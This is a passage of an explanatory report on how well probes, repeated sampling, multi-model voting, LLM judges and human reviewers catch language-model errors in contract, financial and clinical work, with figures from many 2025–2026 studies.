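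The probe's advantage was largest on calculations with the right figures but a wrong result, and on answers with the wrong sign. For the first kind of error, which made up 38% to 53% of the unanimous wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for a combination of all the output signals. For wrong signs, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81. It had no consistent advantage on errors of scale.

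The probe also has to be trained on the kind of question it will be used for. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the other way round, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals. A bank that trains a probe on questions about annual reports can't assume it will work on loan agreements. The bank would need a new set of marked answers, which takes someone's time to prepare unless a program can do the marking, as in FinQA.

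### What a review of one answer in five would catch

Wang also calculated how many errors a reviewer would find by rereading the most suspicious 20% of all FinQA answers.

| Share of errors caught | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, chosen by P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| All errors, chosen by combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| All errors, chosen by probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
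| Confidently wrong answers, chosen by P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Confidently wrong answers, chosen by probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

In 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B, about 301 are wrong. A reviewer who rereads 200 of them will find about 135 errors if the answers are chosen with the probe, 111 with P(True) and 60 at random. Even with a perfect score, the reviewer could find only 200 errors, one for each answer reread. With the probe, about 166 errors remain among the 800 answers that nobody rereads, an error rate of 21%. The probe is a good way to choose which answers to reread, but the others are still not safe to use unchecked.

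For Llama, the probe was no better than the combined output signals at finding errors in general, though it found more of the confidently wrong answers. A firm would have to test both on the model it uses, and it could do so only if it runs that model itself, since a probe needs the model's activations.

These results come from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Wang turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. Every question had a single number as its answer. Wang estimates that the automatic marking was wrong on 4% to 6% of the answers. It is still unknown whether a probe could find a missing exception in a contract, because such an answer has no number to mark and the error is an omission.

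### Agreement on hard science questions

Larger models also repeat errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

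On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with about 52% of all cases, so high agreement hardly reduced the risk of error. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper version, was slightly more accurate, and its answers agreed less often. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time in the same comparison, and 28% in another part of the study where the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

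The 48% shows that high agreement can coexist with a high error rate when questions are difficult for the model. It doesn't indicate how often a current model errs on a notice period, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering, and the GPQA Diamond questions were chosen to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Across all the combinations of model, prompt and test, more agreement tended to go with more right answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that it always did.

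On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. The participants had written their own prompts, so these errors did not depend on a particular prompt. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Ding reordered the options in 48 of the questions. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on only 35%. Both models chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Someone who uses a model to classify clauses from a list of options could expose this kind of agreement by shuffling the list between runs, but not by rerunning the same prompt.

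Ding compared self-consistency with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Self-consistency had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for the other two, but with so few questions these differences could easily be due to chance. None of the three was good enough to be used alone to decide which answers to accept.

A smaller test covered newer models, which Ding asked 48 science questions ten times each. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was the largest of the three and agreed with itself most often, but Sonnet was slightly more accurate. Ding calls this check exploratory, since it used few questions and could not control the randomness of the answers. Opus 4.7 appears to be the newest model with published results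 of this kind, so nobody can yet say how much self-consistency reveals about the errors of the strongest models of late 2026. (Ding also found that models from different companies often chose the same wrong option, which matters when one model checks another.)

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence signals for factual questions mostly had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues also simulated using a confidence signal to decide which answers to withhold when a model is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers with an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Right answers were lost even though the simulated scores were well calibrated.

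This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Better incentives could make a model decline more often, but a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Developers who want a useful product then have a reason to let it guess, even if the tests reward caution.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the model should still give uncertain answers, but with wording that reflects how likely it would be to give the same answer again. A lawyer who reads "probably 90 days, but I am not certain" keeps an answer that may well be right and knows to look up the clause. Hedges must vary from answer to answer to help readers choose what to check.

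This would help with errors that vary between runs. Yona and colleagues accept that it would not help when a model is confident but wrong, and they say only better knowledge would fix those errors. By their standard, Qwen3-8B should have sounded certain about the 19% of its FinQA answers that were wrong and the same in every run.

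## Using other models to check an answer

If a model repeats its error on every run, a user can put the same question to several models and take the majority answer, or ask a second model to look for errors in the first one's work. Both methods depend on the models failing on different cases. If a second model misreads a table the same way the first did, it will give the same wrong figure when asked the question, and will probably approve that figure when asked to review it.

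### What a majority vote can do

Imagine three models that answer yes-or-no questions about contracts, each with an error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%, just as three independent runs of one model would:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose 6% of the questions mislead all three models, perhaps because the contract puts an exception in a distant schedule. Each model still gets 10% of all questions wrong, so it gets 4% wrong for other reasons, or about 4.3% of the questions that don't mislead all three. If those other errors are independent, they make the majority wrong on only another 0.5% of all questions, so the vote is wrong about 6.5% of the time.

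Shared errors also make agreement less informative. With the shared errors, 6.8% of the unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with about 0.1% if the errors were independent. A lawyer who reread only the questions on which the models disagreed would miss the 6% that misled all three.

Adding models can't bring the error rate below 6%, because the added models either get the same questions wrong or are outvoted until they outnumber the rest. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies when a shared influence makes some questions harder for every model. By its formula, if each model errs 10% of the time and half of the variation behind the errors is shared, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong about 3.5% of the time.

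### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

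Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. They suggest that models which look different may be converging, and cite evidence that different networks represent text in similar ways, but they did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that accurate models make few careless errors, so a larger share of their errors comes from questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

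Mistakes in the answer key don't seem to explain most of the overlap between models' errors, at least for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models and found a correlation of at least 0.60 between two models' errors on the same items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

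Tests on legal questions have given similar results. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly.

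Three other models also beat the vote, but the average model scored only about 75%, so the vote was much better than a model picked at random. Voting therefore gives a firm that hasn't tested the models some protection against picking a poor one. If the firm has tested them and knows which is best, letting the others outvote that model would reduce accuracy.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. A few depended on a document the models did not have or on a very recent ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

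Voting has similar limits when models judge other texts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points higher than the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

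Newer models are more accurate judges but may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.4 independent votes, although Hossain and colleagues note that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

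The extra models also cost money. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, but the jury needed three times as much computing.

### Choosing a second model

Using a second model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers resembled those of Gemini 3.1 Pro more than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from the same company as Opus. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judge models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

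Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But that was below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. A weak model's errors may differ from a strong one's mainly because it makes so many more of them.

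In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share few errors. They compressed two models' replies to open-ended prompts together, much as a zip program would. If this saves little space over compressing them separately, the replies have few patterns in common. Across 38 models and ten other tests, pairs with less similar replies tended to share fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

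A firm can test this more directly by giving two models 200 questions with known answers from its own files. If each model gets 20 wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about two of the same questions. If both are wrong on 12, the second model will miss most of the first one's errors.

### Models as reviewers

A reviewing model reads a finished piece of work and lists its problems. It too can miss errors that it shares with the model that produced the work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underrated stronger models by marking their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

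In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 mostly Chinese documents, such as research reports, tender notices and insurance contracts, with 4,123 planted errors. A model had to quote each faulty passage and name the kind of error. GPT-4o did best in the main test, finding 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 48 out of 100. GPT-4o had also generated the errors, which may have helped it.

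Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents scored 64. They found fewer errors than GPT-4o, but more than 80% of their flags were correct. On a small English set, GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct. All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

GPT-4o's scores varied widely by type of error. It scored 81 on wrong units but only 9 on wrong calculations. It also scored higher on missing numbers (63) than on omitted financial elements (27). A missing number leaves a broken sentence, such as one that gives the area of a plot as "square meters" with no figure, while a price report still reads well without the usual change since the previous week.

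In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked whether any had been left out, as a careful reviewer might have.

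Running the same models three times found no further errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak calls the models only partly correlated. Even so, they shared far more blind spots than independent reviewers would. If the 11 set-ups in the results table had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been under 2%. (A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.)

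### Why omissions escape review

AI tools now draft medical notes from recorded consultations, and some providers use a second model, or judge, to check the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges by giving them the consultation transcript and a note with one known error. The researchers had removed a fact that came up in the consultation from 293 notes, and had added or altered something in 202.

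In one test, eight versions of a judge scored pairs of notes, each made up of a faulty note and an intact copy. When the fault was an addition or alteration, they gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge has no intact copy to compare against, so its usefulness depends on how often it flags faulty notes and how often it flags good ones. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. The table gives an example of each, with the rates before and after.

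| Remedy | Notes with an omission flagged | Good notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 40.3% → 4.7% | 31.8% → 5.7% |
| Ask eight times and combine the scores | 4.7% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 6.5% |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Have a program search for a better prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

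The first two remedies mostly raised or lowered the judge's tendency to flag any note, good or bad. The instruction to report omissions helped, but the judge still missed three quarters of them and flagged one good note in eight.

These judges answered without reasoning first. With a large reasoning budget, one of them ranked 67% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. A judge from the Gemini family also did better on single notes, but it was still much worse at omissions than at additions and alterations. The researchers' own commercial tool, one of the judges in the wider study, had the same weakness.

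A judge model can check a dose in a clinical note against the transcript, but if the note omits an allergy, there is no statement to check. To find the omission, the judge first has to work out everything the note should contain, which is much the same task as writing it. The same problem arises with a missed exception in a contract.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty outside medicine in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They asked models to list every item that meets a condition, such as all the words in a short list that contain a double letter. The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at producing the complete set. When the models reviewed finished lists, they noticed a planted extra item six to seven times as often as a planted omission. To confirm that nothing is missing, a reviewer has to produce the complete list, which the models did poorly.

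*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy, and they were far worse at finding deletions than insertions. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost performance. Someone reviewing a contract can't add these placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

### What a checklist can do

A checklist replaces the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular items. Fox and colleagues built a system that first lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and grades how serious it would be to omit each one. It then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the good ones. Putting the same procedure into a single prompt, with a large reasoning budget, raised these figures to 36.9% and 6.2%.

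Both methods still missed most omissions, but they separated bad notes from good ones much better than the open question did. The system also includes the missing fact in each flag, so a doctor can check it without rereading the whole note.

Checking more facts led to more false alarms. A simpler version checked about 62 facts per consultation, including many that a good note would leave out, and flagged almost every good note. Extending the better system's rule from critical facts to less important ones raised detection to 59%, but it then flagged 36% of the good notes. When the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else, the system caught none of the cases and the single prompt caught 7%.

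In contract work, the source of the list depends on what might be missing. If a model's summary might have left out part of a contract, the list should come from the contract. A second model can list every exception to the liability limit without seeing the summary, then check that the summary includes each one. In the supply contract described earlier, this check would have a good chance of finding clause 14's exception for breaches of confidentiality.

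When a contract may lack a term, the list has to come from another source, such as the firm's standard terms. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite an American case in which a contract had no waiver of consequential damages, which are knock-on losses such as lost profits. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the fee. A search for faulty wording might have missed the omission, but the question "which clause waives consequential damages?" would have had no answer in the contract.

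Models handle such specific questions fairly well. *ContractEval* (2025) asked models to find clauses of a named type in commercial contracts. When the contract contained such a clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly replied that there was no related clause about 1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.5% and GPT-4.1 about 7%. These figures don't include cases where the model quoted the wrong clause.

The checklist should name required items, such as a notice period, as well as kinds of error. On part of FinED-Bench, He and colleagues had small models look for one kind of error at a time instead of all kinds at once. The share of errors found rose from 28% to 37% on average, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 37% to 16%. A checklist also can't reveal a missing item that nobody listed.

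### Pooling findings instead of counting votes

Pooling the models' comments raised the number of planted errors found from 71 to 93, but the 15-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model. As with repeated runs of one model, a vote discards a correct finding that only one model makes, while a pool keeps it for a person to check.

Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, five of which contain an error. Three models review it. Each finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound clauses, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The table compares the average results of three rules.

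| Flag a clause if | Errors found, out of 5 | Sound clauses flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One particular model flags it | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| At least two of the three flag it | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Any of the three flags it | 4.7 | 25.7 |

Requiring two flags removes most of the false alarms but finds few extra errors. Accepting any flag finds nearly all the errors, but a lawyer then has to read about 30 clauses. Real reviewers miss some of the same errors, so pooling their flags would find fewer errors than it does here. They may also wrongly flag the same clauses, and those false alarms would pass the two-flag rule.

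Litvak's test did not measure false alarms, so the 93 shows only the benefit of pooling. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. The 11 set-ups in the results table made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates, and others may have identified real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them to find out.

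## How well people catch a model's errors

When several models review a contract, someone still has to decide which of their comments are right. Firms that use a single model usually rely on a person too, such as a lawyer who reads the summary before it goes to the client. This check protects the client only if the person notices the model's errors. In one experiment, doctors missed two thirds of a model's errors.

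### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists studied it in pilots long before language models existed. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss errors that the machine doesn't flag. A writer using a spell-checker, for example, may accept a "correction" to a word that was already right, or leave in a misspelling because the program didn't underline it.

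Both can happen when a lawyer uses a model to review a contract. The lawyer may rely on the model's figure and tell a client that the supplier's liability is capped at £500,000. Or the model may list five risky clauses, and the lawyer may read only those and miss a sixth.

Clinicians have also accepted errors made by older medical software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then received drugs they did not need.

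The way a language model presents an answer can make its errors harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A clause number beside an answer about a contract could reassure a lawyer in the same way, even if the clause doesn't support the answer.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

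In the imaginary set of 2,000 contracts, 1.5% of the extracted values were wrong, so someone checking them all would go through five or six contracts, on average, for each error. After a long run of correct values, the reviewer has little reason to look closely and has had little practice at recognising a wrong one. The reviewer also gets no immediate feedback after missing an error, so a day with three missed errors feels the same as a day with no errors.

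*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the attention of people supervising an AI agent fades quickly after a visible failure. Some tasks contained a silent defect, where the agent's work looked finished but was faulty. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

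Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task and pause more without typing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 people and a coding agent, and reports that participants ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect. Similarly, a financial analyst might confirm that a spreadsheet opens and its columns add up, but these checks would not reveal a figure from the wrong year.

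Reviewers may also lose skill if they stop doing the work themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) 28.4% of the time before this change and 22.4% after it. Because the study compared two periods, something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

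### Experiments with doctors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

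At least 65% of physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed each error, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least a fifth must therefore have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error, so an edit is weak evidence that someone has checked a draft's content.

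In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The experiment was small and simulated. Because every physician worked from drafts, it also can't show whether some of them would have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without AI.

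Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI are still vulnerable to automation bias. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

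Physicians who were offered only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the average scores cover all six cases, as the design suggests, and the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, the loss on those three was about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the advice was therefore probably larger.

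In an earlier experiment that Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. The experiment used no language model. The readings were also simulated, and the radiologists could not examine the patient or ask for more images.

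Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of them could see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

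The cues probably helped, though the benefit may have been small, and it isn't clear from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the colours made the difference. The test also favoured the colours, because the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Models often share real errors, and if all four had made the same error on a case, it could have received a reassuring colour.

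None of these experiments compared doctors working with AI to doctors working without it, so none shows that AI makes doctors do worse. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors must have passed over much correct advice.

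People can therefore also lower accuracy by overruling a model that is right. A separate Medical Economics article reports that when AI alone was better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. Doctors also don't always copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. The trial didn't test doctors with wrong advice, so it can't show whether they would have noticed it.

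### Evidence from law and finance

Few comparable experiments seem to exist for lawyers, accountants, auditors or financial analysts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules on AI in New York's courts and the research that might support them. Lawyers there must check AI-assisted filings, but existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, not how likely reviewers are to notice the failures. Williams says a firm needs to know, for each tool and task, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

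Some studies come close to measuring how well people catch a model's errors. *Better Bill GPT*, a 2025 comparison of models with people who review lawyers' invoices, found that the people were less accurate than the models. But it tested how well they reviewed invoices themselves, not how well they found a model's mistakes. The scores of the two finance students in He and colleagues' test suggest that they found only about half of the planted errors, even though they knew there were errors.

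*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cites a study of how having a say in an AI system's inputs affects auditors' reliance on it. It also cites guidance from international standard-setters on relying too much on automated tools. How much auditors rely on a tool is a different question from how many of its errors they find.

Surveys mostly measure how carefully people think they check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked 380 Indian law students how often they check citations from AI. Students who had come across several invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Bad experiences may make students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to discover invented citations.

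Court cases show that a rule requiring verification isn't enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, an American case that Williams describes, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations.

### How far the clinical results carry over

The conditions behind the doctors' errors also exist in law and finance, where professionals review plausible model text that is usually mostly right. Lawyers and analysts are therefore probably prone to the same bias as doctors and pilots.

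The size of the effect is much less certain. An analyst can often compare a figure with its source, whereas the physicians in the written cases had no document that stated the correct diagnosis. Errors in single figures should therefore be easier to catch, if someone checks the source. A missed exception in a contract is more like the missed ketoacidosis, because the draft reads well and the reviewer has to think of what it leaves out.

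Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in much everyday work. They affected 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study and half of the recommendations in the flawed set in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials. A reviewer who meets one wrong value in 67 has even less reason to stay alert. But lawyers have more reason to check carefully than participants in a simulation, because they face penalties if they sign a filing that is wrong.

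If reviewers of the 2,000 contracts missed errors at the same rate as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, reviewing all 24,000 values would still leave about 240 of the 360 errors. This is an illustration, and the real number could be much lower for dates and names. But a firm can't safely assume the number is close to zero unless it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch.

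### When checking costs as much as the work

People may check carelessly because careful checking takes most of the time the model was supposed to save. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand, checking the model's answer takes c minutes, and the answer is wrong with probability p. If the person redoes the task whenever the check reveals an error, the average time with the model is

c + p × t

Finding a notice period in a long contract might take ten minutes by hand. If the model quotes the clause, checking the quotation takes one minute. If one answer in ten is wrong and the search then has to be done by hand, the average time is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 minutes. But if the question is whether anything in the contract restricts the right to give notice, the only complete check is to read the whole contract, which takes as long as answering the question without the model.

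Review works best when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it. Williams notes that a lawyer can find omissions in a legal draft only by redoing the work. When checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer could decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for the parts that are easy to check. The lawyer could also check everything anyway, or check some of the output and accept the risk on the rest.

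When AI drafts replies to patients, editing can use up the time saved. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A small model matched the sentences and estimated what a clinician would have to add or delete. The best drafts reduced the estimated editing by only 25% to 26%. With a prompt that described what clinicians usually include, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of what it wrote matched anything in that reply.

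Most of the differences between the models' drafts and clinicians' replies aren't errors. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced the estimated editing by 24%, about as much as the best models did. But some of the differences were important omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

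The study did not time anyone. Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts help substantially only if physicians have to change less than 30% of the content. A study at New York University did measure time, and TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

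Review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can notice a wrong dose from memory, but a lawyer reading a summary of an unfamiliar contract has nothing in memory to compare it with.

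### Ways to improve human review

Reviewers who reach their own answer before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. An analyst might write down the growth rate they expect from a quick look at the accounts, and a lawyer might list the exceptions to a liability limit before opening the model's list. If the two answers disagree, they go back to the source. Designers call features that make people think before accepting a machine's answer "cognitive forcing". In an experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues tested such features on nutrition decisions where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and found that the features can reduce overreliance.

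Sánchez still treats it as an untested hypothesis that forming a view before consulting AI helps with clinical diagnosis. The method also takes the most work, because the reviewer does at least part of the task twice. It makes more sense for a few terms that could make a deal fail than for all 24,000 values.

An organisation can also plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular exercises in which people receive advice containing deliberate mistakes. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a batch of 1,000 values, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with nine real errors. The reviewer's detection rate is then about 60%, so the batch probably held about 15 real errors (9 / 0.6), of which about six remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors,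 the true detection rate could easily be 40% or 80%.

The calculation also holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the firm plants wrong dates but the model's real errors are missing exceptions, the estimate will be far too optimistic. Drills could keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but Hunter and colleagues proposed this without testing it, and in *Looks Fine to Me* the effect of seeing a failure seemed to fade after a single correct task. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the file goes to the client.

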